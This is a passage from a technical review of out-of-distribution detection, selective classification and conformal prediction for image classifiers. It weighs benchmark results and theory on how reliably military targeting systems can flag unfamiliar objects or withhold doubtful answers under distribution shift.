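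They call this shortfall irreducible. That seems a little strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. But the detectors they tested stayed well below even this ceiling. One reason was that most dimensions of an embedding are irrelevant to any particular kind of unfamiliar object. Keeping only the most useful dimensions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing them required access to the unfamiliar images, and a selection that worked well for one collection made detection worse on others.

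### Training on samples of the unfamiliar

Outlier exposure supplies some of the missing information by including sample outliers in training. Li and colleagues compared two small networks, one trained this way and one trained in the ordinary way. Outlier exposure improved detection on most collections of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs.

They also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under covariate shift, such as when pictures were blurred or noisy. The penalty had trained the network to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of images, apparently including some pictures of known objects in bad conditions. A military classifier trained this way could become better at detecting new vehicles but fail to recognise an ordinary tank in fog.

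Another option is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network was good at putting bottles and cans in that class, because they resemble cups, but bad at putting hamsters and mice there, which are closer to porcupines. An "anything else" class trained on tractors and buses would probably have the same trouble with a new type of army truck.

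Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of the benefit of training on sample outliers carries over to another kind of outlier. They fitted linear detectors to the embeddings of unchanged classifiers. They tested each detector on new pictures from the outlier collection it was trained on, which is the usual check, and tested a second version on a collection not used in its training. The table gives the average AUROC over 11 networks for ImageNet and six network designs for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

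| Detector | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted without outliers | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear, fitted on outliers | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, only about a quarter of the apparent gain from fitting a detector to example outliers remained when it was tested on a different collection of pictures. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on a new collection than a detector that had never seen an outlier. The fitted detector had mostly learned to recognise a particular set of pictures, and the usual test couldn't reveal this because its pictures came from the same set.

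Using outliers from a separate validation collection to choose a single constant did not inflate the results, and the inflation shrank as Lee and Kang added more collections to the training. Still, a supplier that trains a detector on photographs of five kinds of decoy should test it on a sixth kind. Testing it on held-back photographs of the original five would repeat the usual check and could give a score that the detector won't reach in the field.

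### Why an improbable picture may still be familiar

Generative models seem to address the question more directly, because they estimate how probable a picture is among familiar ones. Li and colleagues point out that a detector needs a different quantity, the probability that the picture is unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule:

p(unfamiliar | x) is proportional to p(x | unfamiliar) ÷ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the picture among familiar ones. The numerator depends on what unfamiliar pictures look like, and training on familiar pictures gives no information about that.

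Their simplest example uses single numbers. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centred on 2. The most accurate model of the familiar numbers is centred on 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood. But if both kinds are equally common, −2 is almost certainly familiar and 2 is probably not. The accurate model has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives larger numbers lower likelihoods throughout and reaches 0.92, the highest AUROC possible in this example.

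How a model divides familiar inputs into categories can also distort its scores. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common in the training pictures, but the dogs come from 1,000 breeds and the cats from 10. A model that learns each breed separately will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, even though both are familiar.

Experiments with real images gave similarly erratic results. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator trained on ImageNet. It detected unfamiliar wildlife pictures fairly well but failed badly on pictures of textures. It could often reconstruct these accurately from noisy versions without having trained on them, so the textures did not seem improbable.

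### What is impossible without assumptions

These failures have a theoretical counterpart. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. In use, the algorithm receives a mixture:

test data = (1 − π) × familiar distribution + π × unfamiliar distribution

The share π is unknown. Fang and colleagues call detection *learnable* across a set of possible situations if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error in each situation as it gets more training examples.

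If the set contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, like the radar echoes of an armed drone and a decoy with a reflector. The best decision for an input in the overlap depends on π and on how often unfamiliar objects produce such an input. The training examples contain neither fact, so collecting more of them won't help. In 2024, Fang and colleagues proved similar results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on π.

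Detection can be unlearnable even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues (2022) proved this for rules of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed that limit and found that detection is still unlearnable in general. This result disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper about which simpler conditions would be enough to make detection learnable.

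A simplified example shows why detecting unfamiliar inputs is difficult. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the only unfamiliar input is one secret number that familiar inputs never equal. After a detector has seen a million familiar numbers, the secret number could lie in any of about a million tiny gaps between them. Accepting everything in the gaps would mean accepting the secret number, but rejecting everything in them would also mean rejecting nearly every new familiar number.

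Detection becomes possible with stronger assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish learning that eventually succeeds from learning that succeeds with a number of examples the developer can fix in advance.

| Assumption about the data | Learnable eventually? | Learnable with a number of examples fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| There is a known minimum gap between them | Yes | Only if the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
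| No overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly | Yes | Only if the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| No overlap, a convex familiar region and a continuous distribution within it | Yes | No |

A "no" means that no algorithm succeeds in all situations that fit the assumption, though one may succeed in some of them.

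The detection algorithm is simplest when a minimum gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the detector can accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms will become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar region.

The number of balls needed can be enormous, though. Covering a square one unit wide takes at least 32 discs of radius 0.1, while covering a 20-dimensional cube of the same width takes more than 10²¹ balls of that radius. Real embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, but familiar pictures probably occupy only a small part of that space, so the number needed in practice could be much lower.

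The theorems don't predict how often a detector will fail in practice, because they cover the worst cases as well as ordinary ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data often have some of the helpful properties. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that detection can be learned when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style, but that no algorithm will work everywhere.

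A supplier can guarantee that a system will flag unfamiliar objects only by assuming something about those objects, such as a minimum difference from the objects in its training data. That assumption might be reasonable for stray animals or farm machinery. It is much harder to defend for a new variant of a known tank, and an opponent who builds decoys has a strong incentive to make them resemble familiar objects.

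### Far from the training data and close to it

Recent benchmark scores are consistent with this. They are excellent for objects very different from the training classes and poor for objects similar to them. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, a strong image classifier, on 14 earlier collections of unfamiliar images and on their own collection, Fi-ImageNet-1k. The table shows three of the results and what they would mean in the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar.

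| Unfamiliar images | FPR95 | Unfamiliar inputs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% | 99 | 45 | 69% |
| NINCO, a checked collection of new classes | 16.9% | 83 | 45 | 65% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 35 | 45 | 44% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because each row uses whichever of the 21 detectors did best on that collection. An operator who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar object will appear can't choose a detector this way. AUROC also makes the last row look better than it is. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, one detector had an AUROC of 0.84 but an FPR95 of 65%.

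Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k from pictures of unfamiliar objects that people had already mistaken for known ones, which makes it a hard test. Other researchers had rechecked ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and found 2,597 that they could not assign to any class. Trained annotators then identified 655 of these as objects from outside the thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray. The collection therefore overstates the difficulty of an average unfamiliar picture, but it may be closer to the military problem, where the dangerous errors involve objects that look like targets.

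The unfamiliar pictures also came from the same source as the familiar ones. In many older collections they came from a different source, so a detector could rely on differences in photographic style rather than the object.

Across eight classifiers and 21 detectors, the lowest FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 64.4%. A version of the Mahalanobis distance that first rescales every embedding to the same length performed best on most of the classifiers, but usually by a small margin. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found a similarly wide spread on a smaller network. Its method accepted 15% of one distant collection and 70% of one closer to ImageNet's classes, compared with 37% and 81% for maximum class probability.

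Some older benchmarks made detectors look worse than they were. Many supposedly unfamiliar pictures contained an object from a known class, so a detector that correctly accepted them was marked wrong. EVA02-L's average FPR95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2% when Rozumnyi and colleagues tested it on samples of 11 collections from which other researchers had removed such pictures.

### How much does broad pretraining help?

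Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many kinds of images improves detection, because a network trained on more varied images learns more of the features that distinguish objects. The benchmark scores support this. Averaged over the 14 earlier collections, the best FPR95 was 57.1% for ResNet-50, which trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes, and 21.2% for EVA02-L, which had much broader training.

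Part of that gain may come from networks having already trained on pictures of the objects that the test treats as unfamiliar. ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that many developers use for pretraining. EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21k and had an FPR95 of 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. DINOv3, about 20 times larger but trained without those labels, had 38.4%. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the two were almost equal, at 65.0% and 64.4%. The networks differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't establish that earlier training explains the gap, but Li and colleagues also warn that it may affect results.

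Vision-language models offer a different way to use broad training, because the written names they match with a picture can include some that aren't on the classifier's list:

s(x) = total match with known names ÷ (total match with known names + total match with other names)

Without the extra names, the best FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 71.8%. It improved to about 51% when Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model suggest 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, and to 6.0% when they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects.

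This partly answers Li and colleagues. Unlike the small network that confused dogs with cats, the broadly trained model had learned enough to tell the Denison barb from an electric ray, and lacked only the right name to compare. An army could give such a model the names of every known military vehicle, farm machine and delivery van in a region. That would probably help a great deal with civilian vehicles, but less with a decoy that nobody has described. The 6.0% also comes from everyday photographs, so it is weak evidence about radar or thermal images.

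### Counting the wrong answers that a monitor stops

Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would miss some errors, because classifiers also make mistakes on familiar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging a safety monitor by how many wrong predictions it stops and how many correct ones it rejects, regardless of whether the inputs are unfamiliar.

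A simulated perfect out-of-distribution detector, which was given the true source of every picture, still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests with new classes. All the errors it missed in those tests were on familiar pictures. It missed more under covariate shift and with adversarial examples. It also rejected many correct answers, because a classifier often classifies brighter or blurrier pictures correctly. In one example, a change in brightness lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but the network still classified over 80% of the pictures correctly.

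Suppose the classifier in the 1,000-input example mislabels 5% of the 900 familiar inputs. It gives 45 wrong answers on familiar inputs and 100 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector stops 100 of these 145 errors. The detector with an FPR95 of 60% stops 40 of the errors on unfamiliar inputs and, if its false alarms fall at random, about 2 of the errors on familiar ones. That leaves 103 wrong answers among the 915 that the system accepts. Real detectors probably stop somewhat more of the errors on familiar inputs, since inputs that the classifier confuses tend to get lower scores.

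The choice of measure also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 scenarios. One, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the training embeddings and flags any input whose embedding falls outside them. It caught the largest share of the classifier's errors but did not stand out in the usual test of detecting unfamiliar inputs. The researchers also improved a simple version of it by leaving out training images the classifier had misclassified, which raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at 68%.

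Their measure is closer to what a user cares about, but it counts a correct answer as safe even if the classifier reached it through a shortcut. A network that identifies a tank from the field around it would be right throughout a test in that field, and a monitor that accepted all its answers would get a perfect score. Testers also need correctly labelled examples of the new conditions, so this measure can't show how a monitor will handle conditions that nobody thought to test. Some errors on familiar inputs may need another safeguard, such as letting the classifier withhold doubtful answers.

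### One part of a safety case

A detector that misses many unfamiliar objects can still be useful if the rest of the system allows for its misses. Hodge and colleagues treat OOD detection as one part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument applies only within the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its designers claim it is safe. The evidence doesn't support that claim outside those conditions, so the system needs a way to detect when it has left them.

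One example is a traffic-sign reader built for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside its design domain, and a detector should flag it. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training set may contain too few examples of it. The reader may also fail on a well-represented sign because training went badly. Engineers can respond to the last two problems by collecting more data or changing the model, but the problem of Chinese signs may require limiting where the car drives itself.

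Some departures from the design domain can be detected without analysing the image. A car's software can check its location, and, as Shaya proposed, a radar system can compare its viewing angle with the angles in its training library. When such checks apply, they are likely to be more dependable than an OOD score. They can't detect a new vehicle on a permitted road or at a permitted angle, so the OOD detector is the only automatic check for that case.

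The detector's measured miss rate should then appear in the safety case. If tests on close relatives of known targets give an FPR95 of 65%, developers have to explain what will prevent errors on the unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses, and they shouldn't rely on the 1.2% that the same classifier achieved on plants. Hodge and colleagues also want developers to specify in advance how the system will respond to an alarm, and how engineers will investigate and correct the cause. A car can usually slow down and stop, and a weapon searching for trucks can hold fire. But people may die if a system that defends a city against missiles holds fire whenever an incoming object looks unfamiliar.

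## Can a classifier withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong?

*Selective classification* lets a classifier withhold any answer that is likely to be wrong, even when the object is familiar and an OOD detector would not flag it. The classifier could withhold its answer on a blurred photograph of an ordinary tank as well as on an unfamiliar object such as a combine harvester.

Withholding low-confidence answers works well when new images resemble the ones engineers used to set up the method. Under distribution shift, confidence becomes a poorer guide to which answers are wrong, and any mathematical guarantees for the method stop applying.

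### Coverage and selective risk

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as an ordinary classifier h paired with a confidence score g and a threshold τ:

answer h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ; otherwise abstain

The simplest choice for g is the maximum class probability. Two numbers then describe the system's performance:

coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

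selective risk = wrong answers given ÷ cases answered

Suppose a classifier would get 900 of 1,000 pictures right if it answered them all. With a threshold, it answers 700 of them and gets 14 wrong, so its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 2%. It withholds 86 wrong answers, but also 214 right ones. Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone, since a system that answers only one easy picture in a thousand can have a selective risk of zero.

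### Chow's rule

The right threshold depends on how harmful mistakes are. Chow's rule, named after the early character-recognition researcher C. K. Chow, compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from abstaining. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, W the loss from a wrong answer and A the loss from abstaining. A right answer has zero loss.

expected cost of answering = (1 − p) × W

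Answering is cheaper when (1 − p) × W is less than A, which rearranges to:

answer only if p > 1 − A ÷ W

If a wrong strike is 1,000 times as harmful as an abstention, the system should act only when the probability that it is right is above 99.9%. But the system has only its confidence score, which can differ from that probability. Suppose that cases scored just above 99.9% are really right 90% of the time. If abstaining counts as a loss of 1, acting on these cases has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, even though the system followed the rule using its scores.

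*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) responds, in effect, that the system only needs to know whether p, the probability that its answer is correct, is above the threshold. If an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 80%, and the system should answer whether p is 88% or 96%. This helps when the threshold is moderate, but at 99.9% the system has to distinguish one error in 1,000 from one in 100, and a small distortion in the scores can hide that difference.

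The harm from withholding an answer, relative to the harm from a wrong one, also varies with the task. For a system defending a city against missiles, holding fire might be half as harmful as firing at the wrong object, and the threshold would fall to 50%. Developers who can't agree on the relative harms can instead cap the selective risk and have the system answer as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as they can. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best strategy for each approach, again assuming that the true distribution is known.

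### Limiting the error rate with held-out data

Engineers can avoid relying on the scores as probabilities by counting mistakes on labelled images kept out of training. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, shows how to turn such counts into a guarantee:

1. Choose a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labels of the held-out "calibration" images.
2. For each threshold, count the calibration images that the system answers (m) and the wrong answers among them (k).
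3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, called the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the highest error rate at which k or fewer mistakes in m answers would still be reasonably likely.
4. Among the thresholds whose upper limit is below the target, use the one that answers the most images.

When there are no mistakes, the bound U has a simple form:

(1 − U)ᵐ = δ

Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is false. With a single threshold and δ = 5%, 59 answers without a mistake are enough to show that the error rate is below 5%. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, so some were likely to look good by luck. Dividing δ by 315 corrects for this but raises the requirement to 171 answers without a mistake.

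The classifier in the experiment labelled small CIFAR-10 pictures and was right 92.9% of the time. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 5%, the best rule answered 84.8% of the test pictures and got 2.05% of those wrong. It withheld roughly 530 of the classifier's 708 errors, along with about 980 right answers. With only 250 calibration images, a score based on the distance between embeddings couldn't meet the target at any threshold.

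The study used one small network, trained once, on clean pictures. Despite its name, ShiftGuard did not test distribution shift, as Gogulapati acknowledges.

The proof requires the calibration images and future images to be independent draws from the same population. Otherwise, the number of mistakes in step 2 is not evidence about future mistakes. If fog later raises the true error rate to 30%, the old count and bound will not reflect the increase.

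Low error targets also require a lot of data. To show an error rate below 0.1%, the level Chow's rule requires in the strike example, the same procedure would need 8,744 answers with no mistakes.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct label. Suppose engineers want the set to contain the correct label 90% of the time and have 99 calibration images. For each image, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, say 0.7. For a new image, the system lists every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

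A picture with 84% for tank, 11% for truck and 4% for bus gets the set {tank}. One with 45%, 40% and 15% gets {tank, truck}. A weapon could use this to abstain by acting only when the set is {tank}.

If the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration images, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label.

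The proof requires all 100 places to be equally likely. This follows from *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 100 pictures has the same probability. Fog breaks this condition because the classifier gives correct labels less probability in fog, which makes a foggy picture more likely to land in the top ten places. When it does, the set misses the correct label.

Even without shift, the 90% guarantee is an average over all pictures. Suppose the classifier gives a single label to 600 of 1,000 pictures, and the weapon acts only on those. The guarantee allows about 100 misses, and if all of them fall among the 600, the weapon is wrong in about 17% of the cases where it acts. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which a system reaches 90% by covering every case of a kind it has seen and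 failing systematically on the rest. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also notes that the average does not guarantee the same rate within subgroups, such as pictures from one region.

The usual guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter version that holds for all but a small share of possible calibration sets. This protects better against an unlucky sample, but not against distribution shift, such as a change in the weather.

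### Guarantees for known kinds of shift

Researchers have extended these guarantees to shifted data, and each extension replaces "nothing has changed" with a narrower assumption about what has changed.

Under covariate shift, engineers can give more weight to the calibration images that resemble the new conditions. Suppose 90% of the calibration images are clear and 10% are foggy, and the classifier misclassifies 2% of the clear images and 20% of the foggy ones. Its overall error rate is 3.8%. In a place where half the images are foggy, the rate is 11%. Engineers can predict this rate by counting every foggy calibration image five times and every clear one about 0.56 times.

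For weighting to work, the people using it have to know how common fog is in the new place, and fog there has to affect the classifier in the same way as before. The general method requires knowing the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more or less common each kind of image has become. If the calibration set contains no foggy images, no weighting can help.

Long and colleagues take another approach, deriving thresholds that guard against every distribution within a set distance of the old one. The engineer has to supply that distance, and might get a reasonable figure for next winter from last winter's images, but hardly for a sensor or front line that nobody has seen yet.

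In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use unlabelled images from the new conditions and treat the classifier's own guesses as the labels. They assume a limit on how much the appearance of each class has changed. In tests on small images, their method reduced the loss of reliability but produced larger sets of possible labels, which for a weapon would mean more abstentions.

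A system that learns the right answer after each decision can correct itself. In *adaptive conformal inference*, the system's set of possible answers grows after a miss and shrinks after a success. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this on tables of data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ordinary conformal sets, built to contain the right answer 90% of the time, did so between 12% and 100% of the time after the shift, depending on the task. The adaptive method restored the average, but its sets became much less informative. The method would be hard to use in targeting, because attackers may never find out what was in a van they destroyed.

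In the same study, two standard tests detected a shift on every task, including those where the sets stayed reliable. Detecting a shift therefore didn't show whether the guarantee had failed.

If the shift can be of any kind, no method can guarantee accurate answers on every input. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee requires either an assumption about the shift or a system that is allowed to abstain. In PQ learning, the algorithm limits the errors among the answers it gives in new conditions, but it may give very few answers there. A related approach lets the algorithm reject the new data as a whole.

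### Five reasons why abstention falls short

Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with a perfect abstainer, which answers every case that the classifier would get right before any that it would get wrong. If the classifier is right in a share a of all cases, the perfect abstainer's accuracy at coverage c is:

1 if c ≤ a

a ÷ c if c > a

With a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the perfect abstainer makes no mistakes up to 80% coverage. At 90% coverage it has to give some wrong answers, and its accuracy is 80 ÷ 90 = 89%. If a real system reaches only 84% at that coverage, the gap is 5 points. Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

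| Source of the gap | What goes wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous data | The image doesn't settle the label, or the labels are unreliable | Repeated labelling |
| A limited model | The classifier is too simple to learn the best rule | A larger network, or training by a stronger one |
| Bad ranking | Some wrong answers score higher than right ones | Scores that use more information |
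| Small samples | Engineers set and test the threshold on too few images | More validation data |
| Imperfect training and distribution shift | Training stops short of the best result, or conditions change | Adapting the model to the new conditions |

The terms interact, so engineers can't always tell how much each one contributes to a gap. For example, a larger network often improves the ranking as well.

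Bad ranking deserves attention because the most common repair for confidence scores barely affects it. Suppose a classifier gives four answers:

| Answer | Original confidence | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 99% | 80% |
| Right | 95% | 70% |
| Right | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong | 60% | 40% |

At 50% coverage, the system gives its two highest-scoring answers, and one of them is wrong. Rescaling lowers the scores but doesn't change their order, so the system gives the same two answers. To do better, it needs a score that ranks the wrong answer below the right ones.

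*Temperature scaling*, which divides all the raw scores by one constant, can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. In tests on CIFAR-100, it greatly improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because the networks disagreed on some of the inputs that a single network got confidently wrong.

Rescaling still matters for a fixed threshold such as 99.9%, because it changes which answers clear the threshold. But calibration can't fix a score that ranks answers badly. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and its score carries no information about which answers are wrong, the only accurate confidence is 90% for every case. Under Chow's rule, the weapon in the strike example would then never fire.

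Rabanser and Papernot also tested classifiers under shift, using tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital in the WILDS collection and increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. As the corruption increased, accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below that of the perfect abstainer. The systems gave wrong answers with high confidence, and abstaining no longer isolated the easy cases.

Their breakdown counts every error equally, so it would have to be extended to handle cases where a false strike is far worse than a missed target. They also leave rejecting unfamiliar classes to future work.

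### Sixteen satellite-image encoders under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on abstention in bad conditions. In their August 2026 study, they measured how accuracy fell under simulated cloud and sensor faults and checked whether the 16 encoders' confidence fell with it. They kept each encoder unchanged, trained a final layer on clean images, and set aside 400 clean images from each dataset for temperature scaling.

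Confidence fell much less than accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15% and calibration error averaged about 0.50. Nearly all the encoders were overconfident, so their average confidence was probably around 65%.

The team then had each system withhold the least confident 10% of its answers. This raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to zero as the cloud thickened. Under the most severe corruption, withholding slightly lowered accuracy for a few encoders, because the answers they withheld were right more often than the answers they gave.

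This result sounds more damning than it is. When only 15% of answers are right, even a perfect abstainer gains just 1.7 points by withholding a tenth of them. A better measure is the gap to the perfect abstainer averaged over every coverage level, which the study also reports. It was 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 at the third of five grades of cloud and 0.201 at the fifth. If the answers were in random order, this average gap would be:

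random gap = −a × ln(a)

Dividing the measured gap by the random one gives a ranking error between 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one:

| Condition | Average accuracy | Most that withholding 10% could gain | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.26 |
| Heaviest motion blur | 47% | 5.2 points | 0.42 |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.51 |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.71 |

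The last two columns are approximate because they are derived from averages over all 16 encoders. They suggest that confidence still carried some information under the heaviest cloud, but much less than on clean images.

Temperature scaling did not help. For the encoders pretrained on satellite images, calibration error at grade 3 was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 afterwards. The scaling constant came from clean images, so it did not account for cloud. Using five final layers instead of one reduced the error for some encoders and raised it for others. Using a Gaussian process as the final layer roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

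Pretraining on satellite images seems to have made overconfidence worse. At grade 3, the satellite encoders had a calibration error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the general-purpose encoders, although the two groups were about equally accurate and well calibrated on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite encoders' embeddings changed less when cloud or noise degraded a picture. They hypothesize that this stability keeps confidence high, because the final layer computes its confidence from the embedding. The evidence is a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable embeddings but was the least overconfident by their measure of confident errors.

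The clouds, noise and blur were all synthetic, and real bad weather may affect the encoders differently. The encoders were also frozen, so the study didn't test whether fine-tuning the whole network would make its confidence more responsive. Heavy cloud is also easier to detect by other means than a subtler change, such as a new region. For example, a separate program could estimate cloud cover and withhold every answer on an overcast day.

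### Evidence that abstention can survive a shift

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. When the model received up to 18 frames of each video, withholding answers below a confidence threshold cut its error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, and it still answered 63.7% of the questions. When it received only six frames, its median confidence stayed at 0.9, which Ortiz takes as proof that the model cannot detect when it lacks evidence.

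But with fewer frames and the same threshold, the model answered only 53.7% of the questions, and about 9% of its answers were wrong, no more than before. The test is small and covers one model, and losing frames is a mild change compared with losing sight of the ground. Still, an unchanged median doesn't show that a threshold has failed, because abstention depends on the lower scores.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, looked for a better score. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score is:

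s(x) = p(x | the classifier is right) ÷ p(x | the classifier is wrong)

This likelihood ratio compares how often an image like x turns up among the classifier's successes and among its failures. Heng and Soh estimate it by dividing the training images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, then comparing how close a new image's embedding is to its nearest neighbours in each group. Their best scores add this estimate to the *margin*, the difference between the classifier's two highest raw scores.

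They tested the scores on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on mixtures of these with shifted ones. For a recent version of CLIP, the ranking errors, on the same scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Score | Ordinary pictures | Drawings added | Severely corrupted pictures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Energy score | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.59 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
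| Margin | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Margin plus neighbour comparison | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The choice of score made a large difference, and the best combination worked about as well on the mixtures as on ordinary pictures. The energy score, designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, ranked CLIP's answers worse than chance on the corrupted mixture. The improvement is partly due to a weak baseline, because maximum class probability works badly with this version of CLIP. For EVA, a more accurate classifier, the best combination reduced the ranking error on ordinary pictures from 0.26 to 0.16.

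These results also help explain why distance wasn't useful in Gogulapati's experiment. Plain distance was worse than maximum class probability in both studies, but distance became useful when Heng and Soh compared an image's distance to past successes with its distance to past failures.

Heng and Soh mainly test covariate shift, including drawings, paintings, new photographs and corrupted images. They argue that this kind of shift is the most relevant for vision-language models, because users can add a missing class to the list of labels. This works only if the user knows what to add. Heng and Soh also report the best results on unfamiliar classes, in a supplementary test.

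The mixtures make the task easier than a full change of conditions, because a score can do well partly by ranking clean pictures above corrupted ones. On a foggy front, there may be no clean pictures. All of Lehmann and colleagues' images at a given grade were degraded, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Heng and Soh's estimates also come from training images, so the estimates may be unreliable when the classifier starts to fail in new ways.

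Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show where to set the threshold. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right are:

odds = s(x) × a ÷ (1 − a)

Here a is the classifier's overall accuracy in the current conditions. Chow's rule requires a 99.9% chance that an answer is right, which means odds of 999 to 1. A classifier that is right 90% of the time needs a likelihood ratio of 111 to reach those odds. If its accuracy falls to 15%, as it does under the heaviest cloud, it needs a ratio of 5,661. A threshold of 111 would then accept answers whose chance of being right is as low as 95%. The system can't correct the threshold without knowing its new accuracy, and measuring that normally takes labelled images.

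Operators may be able to detect a fall in accuracy without labelling the new data. The doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a "suitability filter" that compares a classifier's outputs on new data with its outputs on labelled test data and raises an alarm if accuracy seems to have dropped too far. In experiments, it reliably flagged drops caused by covariate shift. After an alarm, operators could stop using the classifier altogether until engineers had tested it in the new conditions. But the filter is a statistical test on a collection of cases, so the system may already have acted on many of them by the time the alarm sounds.

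## Do these safeguards hold against someone who knows about them?

OOD detectors and confidence thresholds rely on patterns in past images. An opponent who knows these patterns, called an *adaptive attacker*, can design an object to fit them. In tests where the attacker has a copy of the system, these safeguards mostly fail. They can do better when the attacker can't study them, but there is still a mathematical limit on how well any detector can tell a good decoy from a real target.

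### Why past performance stops being a guide

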